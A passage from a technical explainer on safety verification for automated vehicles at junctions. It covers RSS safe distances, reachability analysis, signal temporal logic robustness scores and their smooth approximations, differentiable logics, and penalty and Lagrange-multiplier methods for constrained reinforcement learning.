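- Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_own).
- The front car moves on by v_f² / (2b_front) before it stops, and the rear car can subtract this.

The safe distance is the sum of the first three minus the fourth, or zero if that is negative:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_own) − v_f² / (2b_front).

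Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum safe gap is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

The formula only compares where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that b_own is smaller than b_front. Then, once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from that point on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the formula can fail. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, while the front car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Both need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds match. This may matter in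 practice, because the RSS paper suggests a higher value of b_own for robotic cars.

Two cars driving towards each other need a gap at least as long as their stopping distances combined. With the parameters above and both cars at 15 m/s, that is 79.5 m.

We can prove by induction that a car keeping this distance never hits the one in front. While the gap is safe, the rear car's actions are unrestricted. When the gap reaches the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_own or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The calculation above shows that no collision happens in the meantime, and the next episode starts from a safe gap. Braking this way keeps the car in a controlled invariant set of states from which it can still stop in time. The gap may fall below 25.7 m during the response, so the description of this set must include how much of the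 response time has passed.

Strauss and Mitsch checked the longitudinal part of RSS with a theorem prover. They also compiled their formal model into Python in a way that preserves the safety proof. A simulator can run this code, and monitors derived from the model detect where the simulation deviates from it.

The same calculation applies at a junction. Under RSS, a car without priority must be able to stop before the other route, even after travelling through its response time. At 10 m/s, with the parameters above, it travels 5 + 0.25 m during the response time and 15.1 m while braking, so it needs about 20.4 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² without delay needs 10 m. If A has priority in the running example, B must therefore start its response within 1.16 s, about half the time the largest controlled invariant set would allow.

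### Where the parameters come from

The safe distance changes a lot with the parameters:

| Change to the example at 15 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Own braking of 5 m/s² | 19.3 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 36.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 38.1 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

The front car's maximum braking rate is unknown, so the rear car's controller has to assume one. If it assumes 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the 25.7 m gap is 1.6 m too short and the proof no longer holds. Assuming a higher rate covers more cases but requires a longer following distance. At the extreme, the controller treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They conclude that regulators should set the assumed braking limits, since these values determine what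 one road user may assume about another.

The engineers' association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. According to the working group's page, *WG*, the standard defines, for a set of scenarios, a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values and ranges for these assumptions. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

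One way to set bounds on the motion of other road users is to measure traffic. Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the method of IEEE 2846 to extract such bounds from uniD, a set of traffic recordings. These bounds describe what drivers did at the recorded places. A driver elsewhere can exceed them, and a safety proof that uses them does not cover that driver.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

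These rules do not appear to settle the RSS parameters. According to a report of the March 2026 session on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Some specific numbers do appear, such as the deceleration of 4 m/s² that a proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would set in a table on fallback behaviour. But manufacturers will probably have to choose and defend most of their assumptions themselves.

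### How controlled invariant sets combine under "or" and "and"

A union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and the command for that set keeps the cars in it, and therefore in the union. So if designers have two such sets of safe states, they can accept a state that is in either.

This doesn't work for "and", because two sets may require different commands in the same state. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rule making a car accelerate when another approaches fast from behind would contradict the duty to brake for a car in front. RSS avoids such conflicts along the lane by setting only upper limits on the car's acceleration. The car can compute the limit for each neighbour separately and obey the lowest.

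The result about unions suggests treating each of the four conditions for crossing paths separately, which is safe but too strict. For "A is before the zone", the largest controlled invariant set consists of the states in which A can still stop before the zone. A controller restricted to this set would never let A enter the zone. For "A is past the zone", the set consists of the states in which A has already crossed, so it excludes every state in which A still has to cross.

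The union of all four sets allows the cars to cross. A can drive through while B is able to stop. Once A has left, their state is also in the set for "A is past the zone", so B can go. But the union leaves out some safe states. For example, with A at −6 m and B at −9 m, neither car can stop and neither is past the zone, so the state is in none of the four sets.

The safe crossing from that state depends on switching from one disjunct to another in time. A enters the zone after 0.57 s, and only p_B ≤ 0 holds until A leaves at 1.25 s, when p_A ≥ 8 starts to hold as well. B enters at 1.37 s, after which only p_A ≥ 8 holds. The switch is possible because both disjuncts hold for 0.12 s. If B starts at −8 m instead, p_B ≤ 0 stops holding by 1.11 s, before p_A ≥ 8 can hold.

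A method that follows one disjunct at a time must check that the cars can reach a state where both the current disjunct and the next one hold. "A is before the zone" and "A is past the zone" never hold together, so A can cross the zone only while B is outside it.

If the cars don't reverse, one of them goes first in every safe crossing, so checking the two orders separately misses no safe states. A state is outside the capture set, meaning a collision can still be avoided, exactly when "A first" or "B first" works. The table above therefore has only two rows per state.

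### Deriving the condition for a turn across traffic automatically

Working out such conditions by hand gets harder when drivers react to each other. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that derives the condition for a car turning right across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the left, while both directions have a green light. The program looks for the positions and speeds from which the turning car can safely continue for its response time and then brake as hard as possible until it stops.

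The oncoming car may accelerate, brake or keep its speed. Once it sees the turning car in the shared zone, it has to brake after its own response time. The model covers everything the oncoming car might do by using its fastest and slowest possible versions, and counts it as inside the zone from when the fastest could arrive until the slowest has left.

The model is a graph of modes. In one mode, for example, the turning car has not reached the zone and is braking while the oncoming car is inside it. Each mode has equations of motion, and events such as entering the zone or stopping move the model from one mode to another. Haydon and colleagues build the graph from six smaller graphs, which describe each car's position, speed and response timer.

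The program then works backwards:

1. A mode with both cars in the zone gets the condition "false", because no state in it is acceptable.
2. A final mode gets the condition "true". In these modes, one car is past the zone or both have stopped, with at most one of them inside.
3. For every earlier mode, the program looks at each event that could come next. It works out when that event comes first and leads to a mode whose own condition holds.
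4. It joins these cases with "or" to get the condition for the mode.

The condition for the starting mode describes which states remain safe. It contains an "or" because the events can happen in different orders, and each order is safe for different positions and speeds. The calculation took a couple of minutes, helped by some conditions the researchers supplied by hand, such as the turning car's speed never being negative.

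Haydon and colleagues tested the result by simulating 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations of the oncoming car, for a total of 23,328 simulations. Maximum braking was 5 m/s² and the response time was 0.3 s.

| | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one of eight simulations | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any of them | 2,296 | 62 |

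The zero follows from the proof, but it is still a useful check on the software. The 62 is more interesting. These rejected states are under 3% of all the starting states that had no collision, so the condition rejects few states unnecessarily. Some of the 62 may actually be unsafe, because each simulation kept the oncoming car's acceleration constant until that car had to brake, and a driver who varies it might still cause a collision.

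Among the 558 unsafe states, the number of simulations that ended in a collision varied widely. Haydon and colleagues point out that it would be hard to identify by testing the states where only a rare behaviour of the oncoming car leads to a crash, while their condition covers all behaviours by construction.

The condition covers only braking. A turning car that fails it might still be able to accelerate out of the way, but that response would need its own condition. Haydon and colleagues suggest building a catalogue of such responses and choosing one whose condition holds, which amounts to joining the conditions with "or".

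They also cite a study in which the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS software library was guarding it. They attribute this to the library's rule, which essentially only enforced the following distance and did not address crossing traffic.

A derived condition can also guard a controller that nobody can analyse, such as a neural network. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, let the unknown controller drive as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple program takes over and carries out the response, usually braking. The safety proof uses the condition and the response but doesn't require a model of the controller.

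Eberhart and colleagues also combine two such guards for a car that has to pull over and stop. The first guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place, assuming other vehicles keep their speed. If one of them doesn't, the second guard takes over, which no longer aims for the stopping place and only avoids a collision.

### Reachability analysis

The formulas for earliest and latest arrival work because each car moves along a line and the extreme commands are the worst cases. For other kinds of motion, researchers compute the capture set numerically with reachability analysis.

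For each state, V is the lowest value c will reach under the commands that keep that minimum as high as possible. A collision is unavoidable from any state with negative V, and these states form the capture set. With A at −6 m and B at −8 m, c is 8 but V is −0.44. With B at −9 m instead, c is 9 and V is +0.33. The two states look equally safe by their positions, but a collision is unavoidable only from the first.

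The computation goes backwards in time. With no time left, V equals c. With one more time step, V is either the current c or the best V that the cars can reach in a single step, whichever is lower:

V_new(x) = min( c(x), max over u of V_old(next state after x under u) ).

A program applies this rule to every state on a grid and repeats until it has covered a long enough period. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation called a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

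The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of cars, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Each car has two state variables, position and speed. With 100 grid points per variable, two cars need 100⁴ points, or 100 million, which a laptop can store. Each additional car multiplies this by 10,000, so three cars need a trillion points and five need 10²⁰.

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to speed up this kind of analysis in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*. They work with backward reachable tubes, which are sets of states from which a system can reach a target within a given time. A second type of tube contains the states from which the system will reach the target within that time whatever command it receives. If the target is the bad set, this second tube is the capture set for that period.

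A program can combine tubes it has already computed, but the result is not always correct. For "or", it takes the better of the two values at each state. If there are no disturbances, as Choi and colleagues assume, this is exact for a choice between two complete plans, such as "A first" and "B first", but not for a constraint that the vehicle may satisfy through different disjuncts at different times. For example, combining the tubes for the four position conditions gives the union of four sets described above, which leaves out some safe states. For such a constraint, the "or" has to be inside c before the computation starts.

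For "and", the combination can accept states it should reject. For example, a car may be able to reach either of two places within ten minutes, but not both. Choi and colleagues deal with this by computing a separate tube for every order of visits and taking the union of the tubes. The number of orders grows from 6 for three targets to 120 for five, which is one reason they want each computation to be fast.

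One method solves the equation on a grid, then trains a network on the results to approximate the value at a given state and time. The loss combines the squared error with an extra penalty for states whose true value is on the unsafe side of zero but for which the network's output is too favourable. This penalty biases the network towards caution. The trained network runs much faster than the original solver, which makes it suitable for monitoring a moving vehicle.

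This does not prove that the network is right about any particular state. The training loss is an average over grid points, so it can be low even when the errors at a few points are large, and it guarantees nothing about the states in between. The penalty makes wrong "safe" answers less likely but does not rule them out. The network saves time while the vehicle is driving, but the curse of dimensionality remains during preparation because the training data come from the grid that was too large in the first place.

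A safety guarantee would need a bound on the network's largest error. If the network for the two cars were never wrong by more than 0.5 m, a controller could treat every state with an output above 0.5 m as safe. But it might then reject some safe states. With A at −6 m and B at −9 m, for instance, the true value is 0.33 m, so a safe crossing exists, but the output could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.83 m. The controller would reject the state if the output were 0.5 m or below.

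## Adding time: temporal logic and its numerical scores

The conditions so far describe the cars at a single moment. A requirement such as "B stays before the zone until A is past it", or any requirement with a deadline, describes a whole run. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". One version, signal temporal logic (STL), also gives each run a numerical score for how much it met or missed the requirement. A training program can then try to raise that score.

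### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

STL formulas start from predicates, which are inequalities of the form g(x) ≥ 0 on the state x. For "B is before the zone", g is −p_B. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, define three temporal operators, each with a time window:

- "Always φ" holds if φ holds at every moment in the window.
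- "Eventually φ" holds if φ holds at one or more moments in the window.
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from now up to and including that moment.

Three requirements for the junction are then:

1. The cars are never both in the zone: always (p_A ≤ 0 or p_A ≥ 8 or p_B ≤ 0 or p_B ≥ 8).
2. B gives way to A: (p_B ≤ 0) until (p_A ≥ 8).
3. Both cars cross within 10 s: eventually (p_A ≥ 8) and eventually (p_B ≥ 8), each with a window of 10 s.

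The deadline is necessary because a car can stay safe by never entering the zone. If both cars brake at 5 m/s² from the start, they stop at least 20 m before the zone and satisfy the first requirement forever. If A drives through and B stays parked, they satisfy both the first and the second. B has to cross only because of the third requirement. Its 10 s deadline is generous, since B leaves the zone at 4.97 s when it gives way with the least braking.

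Because it uses "until", the second requirement can be met only if A gets past the zone. If A breaks down 50 m before the junction, the formula fails whatever B does. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses a weak "until", which also holds if the second condition never comes true and the first holds throughout. The weak version suits a rule for B better, because B can't make A move.

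A simulated run should also continue until both cars have crossed or stopped. If neither car brakes and the simulation stops at 3.0 s, A is at the edge of the zone and B is 2 m before it, so the run satisfies the first requirement even though the collision became unavoidable at 2.32 s.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Researchers have written parts of several countries' traffic law in this way. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. They split each rule into a premise about the traffic situation and a conclusion about what the car must do, and added exceptions to the premise. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) deals with the 14 junction rules of the UK Highway Code, which include giving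 way to traffic on the main road and waiting for a safe gap.

A phrase like "safe gap" must be defined before a program can check it. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) describes it as three adjoining stretches of road: the space the car occupies, free road up to the junction, and a gap on the junction large enough for the car. *Traffic Scenario Logic* (2024) classifies a vehicle's relation to a crossing point as "yet to pass", "currently passing" or "already passed", which matches the three cases used here for the conflict zone.

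In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) formalised five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, "right before left", priority signs and left turns. They based the rules on the German traffic regulations, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They used metric temporal logic, which has time windows like those of STL, so it can express that a car must stand still at a stop sign for 3 s.

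The last three rules have the same conclusion: the car either stays off the intersection or does not endanger the other vehicle. Maierhofer and colleagues define "endanger" with times and distances. A car in the conflict area must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m behind it, and the other vehicle must not reach the area within 1 s. A car must also wait 0.5 s after the other vehicle leaves the area before entering.

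If A has priority in the running example, B therefore has to brake harder than 0.83 m/s², the deceleration at which it would reach the zone just as A leaves. To enter 0.5 s later, at 4.3 s, B has to brake at 1.19 m/s². B could also comply by waiting forever, because "stays off the intersection" is one of the alternatives, so a controller trained on these three rules would still need a deadline.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules on recordings from two German intersections with traffic signs and on simulated traffic. Almost all the recorded vehicles obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so obeyed that rule automatically, which means the rate among those that did pass one was below 90%. Most violations were by drivers who rolled slowly over the line. In the traffic-light simulations, about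 18% of the vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

The formalisation leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, congestion and blocked views. It accounts for a car's ability to comply only at yellow lights, where a car may continue if stopping would require braking harder than 4 m/s². Later work checks whether vehicles can meet a whole set of requirements. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) specifies requirements such as "eventually exit intersection with 30 km/h", and *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) uses reachability analysis to test whether all the vehicles can pass safely while meeting the specification.

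### Scoring a run with a single number

A true-or-false verdict gives an optimiser no direction to move in. STL therefore has a second reading, in which every formula has a robustness score. Uzun and Açıkmeşe give the standard definition, in which "and", "or" and "not" work as they did for the number c:

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ 0 | g(x) |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
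| φ and ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the higher of the two scores |
| always φ | the lowest score of φ in the window |
| eventually φ | the highest score of φ in the window |
| φ until ψ | at each moment in the window, the lower of ψ's score then and φ's lowest score so far; then the highest of these values |

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. Zero is the borderline.

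If neither car brakes in the running example, A is at 5 m and B is at 3 m after 3.5 s. The four alternatives then score as follows:

- A before the zone: −5
- A past the zone: −3
- B before the zone: −3
- B past the zone: −5

The highest, −3, is the score of the "or" and equals c. This is the lowest score the "or" takes during the run, so the requirement "never both in the zone" also scores −3. The "until" formula scores −3 for "A goes first" and −5 for "B goes first". The order with the higher score is easier to reach, in this case because A needs to gain less time on B than B would need to gain on A.

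The scores cause a problem when requirements of different kinds are joined by "and". In this model, a collision never scores below −4, the value when both cars are in the middle of the zone, but missing the deadline can score much lower. If both cars brake fully from the start, they stop at −20 m and −22 m, and their deadline scores are −28 and −30. The combined score is then −30, while the run with the collision scores −3. A program that maximised this score would choose the collision over braking.

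The designer has to correct for this, for example by dividing the deadline scores by 100, which raises the parked cars' score to −0.3. Uzun and Açıkmeşe describe scores that weight each part by its relative importance. Keeping safety as a separate constraint is more reliable, because then no gain elsewhere can make up for a collision.

### Why only one disjunct and one moment affect the score

A simulator that checks the four inequalities at 50 moments produces 200 numbers, but the score of −3 depends on only two of them, the values for "A past" and "B before" at 3.5 s. Small changes to the other 198 do not change the score. If one of those two values were slightly higher, the score would depend on that one alone.

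Uzun and Açıkmeşe use the term "locality" for the score's dependence on a single instant and "masking" for one part of a formula hiding the others. For example, if the combined score is −30 because B missed its deadline, the gradient contains no information about how close the cars came to each other.

Disjuncts often have equal scores at the moment when the score of the "or" is lowest. The score for "A past" rises as A drives through the zone, and the score for "B before" falls as B approaches and enters it. The score of the "or" is the higher of the two, which is lowest when they are equal.

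At a tie the maximum has a kink, so it has no ordinary derivative. Moving A forward by 1 m raises the score to −2, but moving it back by 1 m leaves it at −3. Automatic differentiation software typically either picks one of the tied entries or splits the derivative between them. If it picks "A past", only A receives a signal to speed up, and if it picks "B before", only B receives a signal to slow down. Both signals are correct, but a small change in the cars' motion can switch the signal from one car to the other between training steps.

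With both cars at 4 m, all four alternatives score −4. An even split between them gives a zero gradient, because moving A forward improves "A past" as much as it worsens "A before", and the same holds for B. Away from this point, the gradient leads towards a nearby edge of the zone. The starting policy therefore largely determines which car goes first, and a gradient method can settle on the slower order.

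### Smoothing the maximum

A common remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth function. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, discuss the log-sum-exp, which for scores s₁ to s_m is

(1/k) · ln(e^(k·s₁) + … + e^(k·s_m)).

The number k sets the sharpness. At 3.5 s, the formula gives −2.18 with k = 1 and −2.93 with k = 10, compared with an exact maximum of −3. Every alternative now affects the result. With k = 1, the two tied alternatives have a weight of 0.44 each and the other two 0.06 each. Moving A forward or B back therefore raises the score at a rate of 0.38 per metre.

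Both values are too high. The log-sum-exp always exceeds the maximum, by up to (ln m)/k, because the lower scores add to the sum. This error is dangerous when the maximum is just below zero, because a violation can then be scored as a pass.

Suppose B brakes at 0.71 m/s² instead of the necessary 0.83. The cars are then in the zone together for about 0.12 s. The exact score reaches its lowest value, −0.5, at 3.75 s, when A is at 7.5 m and B is at 0.5 m. With a sharpness of 1, the smoothed score is +0.19 at that moment and stays positive throughout the run, so a program that takes the lowest smoothed score would accept the collision.

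Subtracting the largest possible error fixes this. With four alternatives, the correction is (ln 4)/k, which is 1.39 m for a sharpness of 1 and 0.14 m for a sharpness of 10. The corrected value never exceeds the exact maximum, so a positive score again guarantees that one of the alternatives holds. Researchers call such a score sound. However, the correction also makes the program reject some safe runs with small margins.

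Gilpin and colleagues propose a different sound maximum, an average of the scores that gives higher scores exponentially more weight. An average can't exceed the highest score, so it needs no correction.

| Method | A at 5 m, B at 3 m | A at 7.5 m, B at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | −3.00 | −0.50 |
| Log-sum-exp, sharpness 1 | −2.18 | **+0.19** |
| Log-sum-exp, sharpness 1, minus ln 4 | −3.57 | −1.19 |
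| Log-sum-exp, sharpness 10 | −2.93 | −0.43 |
| Log-sum-exp, sharpness 10, minus (ln 4)/10 | −3.07 | −0.57 |
| Weighted average, sharpness 1 | −3.24 | −0.51 |

(For this junction, subtracting (ln 2)/k would be almost enough. A can't be close to both ends of an 8 m zone at once, so at most two of the four scores can be near zero during a collision. The remaining error is less than a millimetre.)

The minimum used for "and" and "always" also has a log-sum-exp version, but it errs on the low side, which is safe. In a nested formula, the errors add up from level to level. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) gives a method for calculating the errors of different smooth scores.

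### Long runs and diluted gradients

The number of alternatives is small for two cars, but "eventually" and "until" take a maximum over every moment in their time window, and there can be thousands. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) show in *SparseMax-∂STL* that "until" is especially prone to ties. Their example is a robot arm that must stay out of the area where a person reaches until it has picked up a part. Suppose the arm crosses that area briefly before the pick. Every later moment when the arm is at the part could end the "until", but the earlier violation lowers all their scores to the same value. With 1,000 tied moments and a sharpness of 10, the log-sum-exp maximum adds 0.69 to the score, which can make a small violation score as satisfied.

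Subtracting the largest error makes the score sound again, but on a long run the gradient still spreads over many harmless moments, and little of it reaches the violation. For example, a car in a queue might keep 5 cm more than its minimum gap at every check except one, where the gap is 10 cm too short. If the designer allows an error of 20 cm in the smooth minimum, the violating moment's weight in the gradient is 0.24 in a run of 100 checks and 0.15 in a run of 1,000.

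Damera and colleagues replace the log-sum-exp with a function based on sparsemax, which assigns a weight of exactly zero to entries far from the best one. The weights add up to 1 and maximise the weighted average of the scores minus a penalty for concentrating the weight on few entries. A constant shift then makes the result sound. The function's error has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the number of entries. In the queue example, with the same allowed error, the violating moment has a weight of about 0.38 in both runs.

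Damera and colleagues tested this in simulation on a simple steered vehicle and a seven-joint robot arm. As the arm's task grew from 10 s to 80 s, the weight on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with the corrected log-sum-exp and stayed at 1 with sparsemax. When they optimised the vehicle's path, constraining the uncorrected log-sum-exp score produced a path that broke the specification, while constraining the sparsemax score produced one that met it with the required margin. These tests optimised individual trajectories, and the proofs cover only the moments that the program checks. They claim the immediate benefit for updates only with first-order methods, which follow the gradient directly. Most neural network training uses such methods, so the result may carry over.

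### Products of violations and averaged scores

A program can also encode "or" by multiplying violations. The product is zero if any violation is zero, just as "or" holds if any of its constraints holds. At 3.5 s the four violations are 5, 3, 3 and 5 m, so the product is 225. If B moves back to the edge of the zone, its factor becomes zero and so does the product. A training program would minimise this product.

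All four factors contribute to the gradient, so both cars receive a signal. But the product becomes very small near a corner of the zone. For example, it is only 0.62 with A at 7.9 m and B at 0.1 m, even though the cars are in collision. It is also zero for every safe state, so it gives no reward for keeping a larger margin.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe use products of squared violations for obstacles of the form "if the vehicle is between these two x-values, it must stay above this y-value", which is a three-way "or". They integrate the product over time, so a violation between two checks still counts. In one example, a simulated vehicle avoids two such obstacles in 7 s, with the optimiser setting the command at only six points, 1.4 s apart. A program that checked only those points could miss a car driving through the whole conflict zone at 10 m/s. In a larger example, a quadrotor passes through gaps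 in three moving barriers and visits two moving targets. The optimiser also chose the flight time, reducing it from an initial guess of 10 s to 7.3 s.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe warn that plain products and sums can be poorly scaled. Their main method uses averages. When all alternatives of an "or" fail, the score is minus the geometric mean of the violations, apart from a small smoothing constant. At 3.5 s this gives −3.87. When some alternatives hold, the score is the root mean square of their margins, counting failed ones as zero. The score always has the correct sign, but its size isn't a distance. With A in the middle of the zone and B 1 m before it, the exact score is 1 and the averaged score is 0.5.

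This method spreads the signal over several moments and subformulas, which helps with "always" but helps less with the four-way "or" at a junction. At 3.5 s, moving A forward raises the averaged score by only 0.13 per metre, because the gain for "A past" and the loss for "A before" nearly cancel. The log-sum-exp with a sharpness of 1 gives a clearer signal here, 0.38 per metre, because it favours the nearest alternative.

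### Differentiable logics

Differentiable logics are similar encodings developed for training neural networks. They convert a logical requirement into a loss that the training program adds to its usual one. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) compares several. In one of them, DL2, the loss is zero when the requirement holds. The condition x ≤ y has the loss max(0, x − y), "and" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them, so DL2 gives the same 225 for the two cars at 3.5 s. The paper's overview table has the sum and product swapped, which would make "or" fail whenever one alternative failed. Fuzzy logics instead use degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a designer would first have to convert the distances in metres to that scale.

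No differentiable logic has every desirable property. One is shadow-lifting, which means that improving either part of an "and" improves the whole. The minimum lacks it, because if two requirements both score −3, raising one score leaves the result at −3. A sum has it, but counts a requirement twice if the designer writes it twice. Chevallier and colleagues report that if an "and" has shadow-lifting, either repeating a requirement or regrouping the requirements can change the score. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, which found that the steepness of the loss mattered more for learning than properties such as shadow-lifting.

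The code can also contain mistakes. Chevallier and colleagues point to earlier work on training with temporal logic in which the program differed from the published mathematics, partly because of how it treated the end of a run. They defined their own loss and its derivative in a theorem prover, proved that the loss agrees with the logic, and generated the program code from the proven definitions. A network trained with this loss learned to plan paths that satisfied the given requirements. The proof covers only the loss function, so a trained network can still violate the requirements.

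### Training a drone controller with logical requirements

A controller can also be trained directly on STL scores. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) backpropagates the gradient of the score through simulated runs, and reinforcement learning can use the score as a reward. Flinkow and colleagues take a simpler approach without temporal operators, in which each requirement has the form "whenever the input is in this region, the output meets this condition".

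The main example is a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, receives the drone's speed, pitch and position and moves the drone's centre of mass so that the drone glides along a straight line. In each training step, the program searches the input region for the point where the network violates the requirement most. It then adds the loss at that point to the ordinary loss for matching the training data.

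The table shows how often the networks met each requirement when a search program tried to make them fail.

| Requirement | Ordinary training | With DL2 | With fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Close to the line at a suitable pitch: intermediate output | 0% | 95.3% | 82.8–85.9% |
| Above and close to the line, fast, pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
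| Close to the line: output changes only gradually | 0% | 71.9% | 93.8% |

Random testing can make a controller look much safer than it is. On randomly chosen inputs, every network trained with a logical loss scored 100%, and the ordinary network scored 96.9% on the first requirement. Under the search, the ordinary network's score on that requirement fell to 34.4%.

The gain came with lower accuracy. The typical difference between the network's output and the training data rose from 0.00036 to between 0.00066 and 0.0022, depending on the requirement and the logic. The largest of these errors is about 18% of the output's range, which is only 0.012. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each test had only 64 cases and that 98.4% means one failure.

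None of the four requirements has an "or" in its condition on the output, so the results don't show how well these losses handle a choice between two safe actions. Flinkow and colleagues describe a requirement that does: an aircraft collision-avoidance network must rate at least one of the four turning commands as high as "clear of conflict" or higher. They did not train on it, because the network's training data are not public.

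The method would also need changes for a junction. It defines input regions by a fixed lower and upper limit for each input, but "A is closer to the zone than B" compares two inputs. A designer could approximate that condition with many small regions, but every training step would then need more searches. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind provide almost no formal guarantees, and the search during training can miss the worst input.

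## Training with penalties, multipliers and constrained reinforcement learning

A robustness score measures how badly a run violates a requirement, but training also requires balancing that violation against speed and comfort. The simplest way to do this is to assign a fixed penalty to a collision.

### The price of a crash

With a fixed penalty, the best policy still accepts some risk of a crash to save time. If hurrying through the junction gains 2 points of reward over waiting and the penalty for a crash is 100, hurrying breaks even at a crash risk of 2%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the break-even risk to 0.02%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

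Large penalties also make training noisy. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 crossings and the penalty for each crash is 10,000 points, the expected penalty is 1 point per crossing. A batch of 1,000 simulated crossings contains no crash about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. A batch with one crash gives an estimate of 10. The program has to detect a 2-point improvement in speed despite errors of that size.

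If nothing is random, a finite penalty of the right shape can rule out collisions completely. In the running example, let A hold its speed while B brakes at a constant rate until it enters the zone. Avoiding the collision then adds 1.3 units of discomfort for B. Let the depth of a violation be −c, the smallest distance by which any of the four position conditions fails.

- **A fixed fee per collision** is enough if it exceeds 1.3 units. But every colliding run pays the same fee, so the fee has no useful gradient.
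- **A fee proportional to the greatest depth** is enough from about 0.8 units per metre. Close to the limit, braking 0.1 m/s² less saves 0.35 units of discomfort and makes the violation 0.43 m deeper.
- **A fee on the squared depth** is never quite enough, because it grows too slowly near zero. With a weight of 10 per square metre, the best policy still leaves a violation of about 4 cm, and with a weight of 100, about 4 mm.

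### Adjusting the price with a multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process separates the two quantities. Each run has a total reward and a total cost, and the policy should maximise the expected reward J_R while the expected cost J_C stays at or below a limit d. The designer chooses an acceptable amount of cost, and training finds the price. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe the standard approach, which combines both quantities in one objective,

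L = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost and is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate J_R and J_C.
2. Change the network's weights to increase L, treating λ as fixed.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(J_C − d), or by zero if that is negative. The number η is a step size.

The price therefore rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while it stays below.

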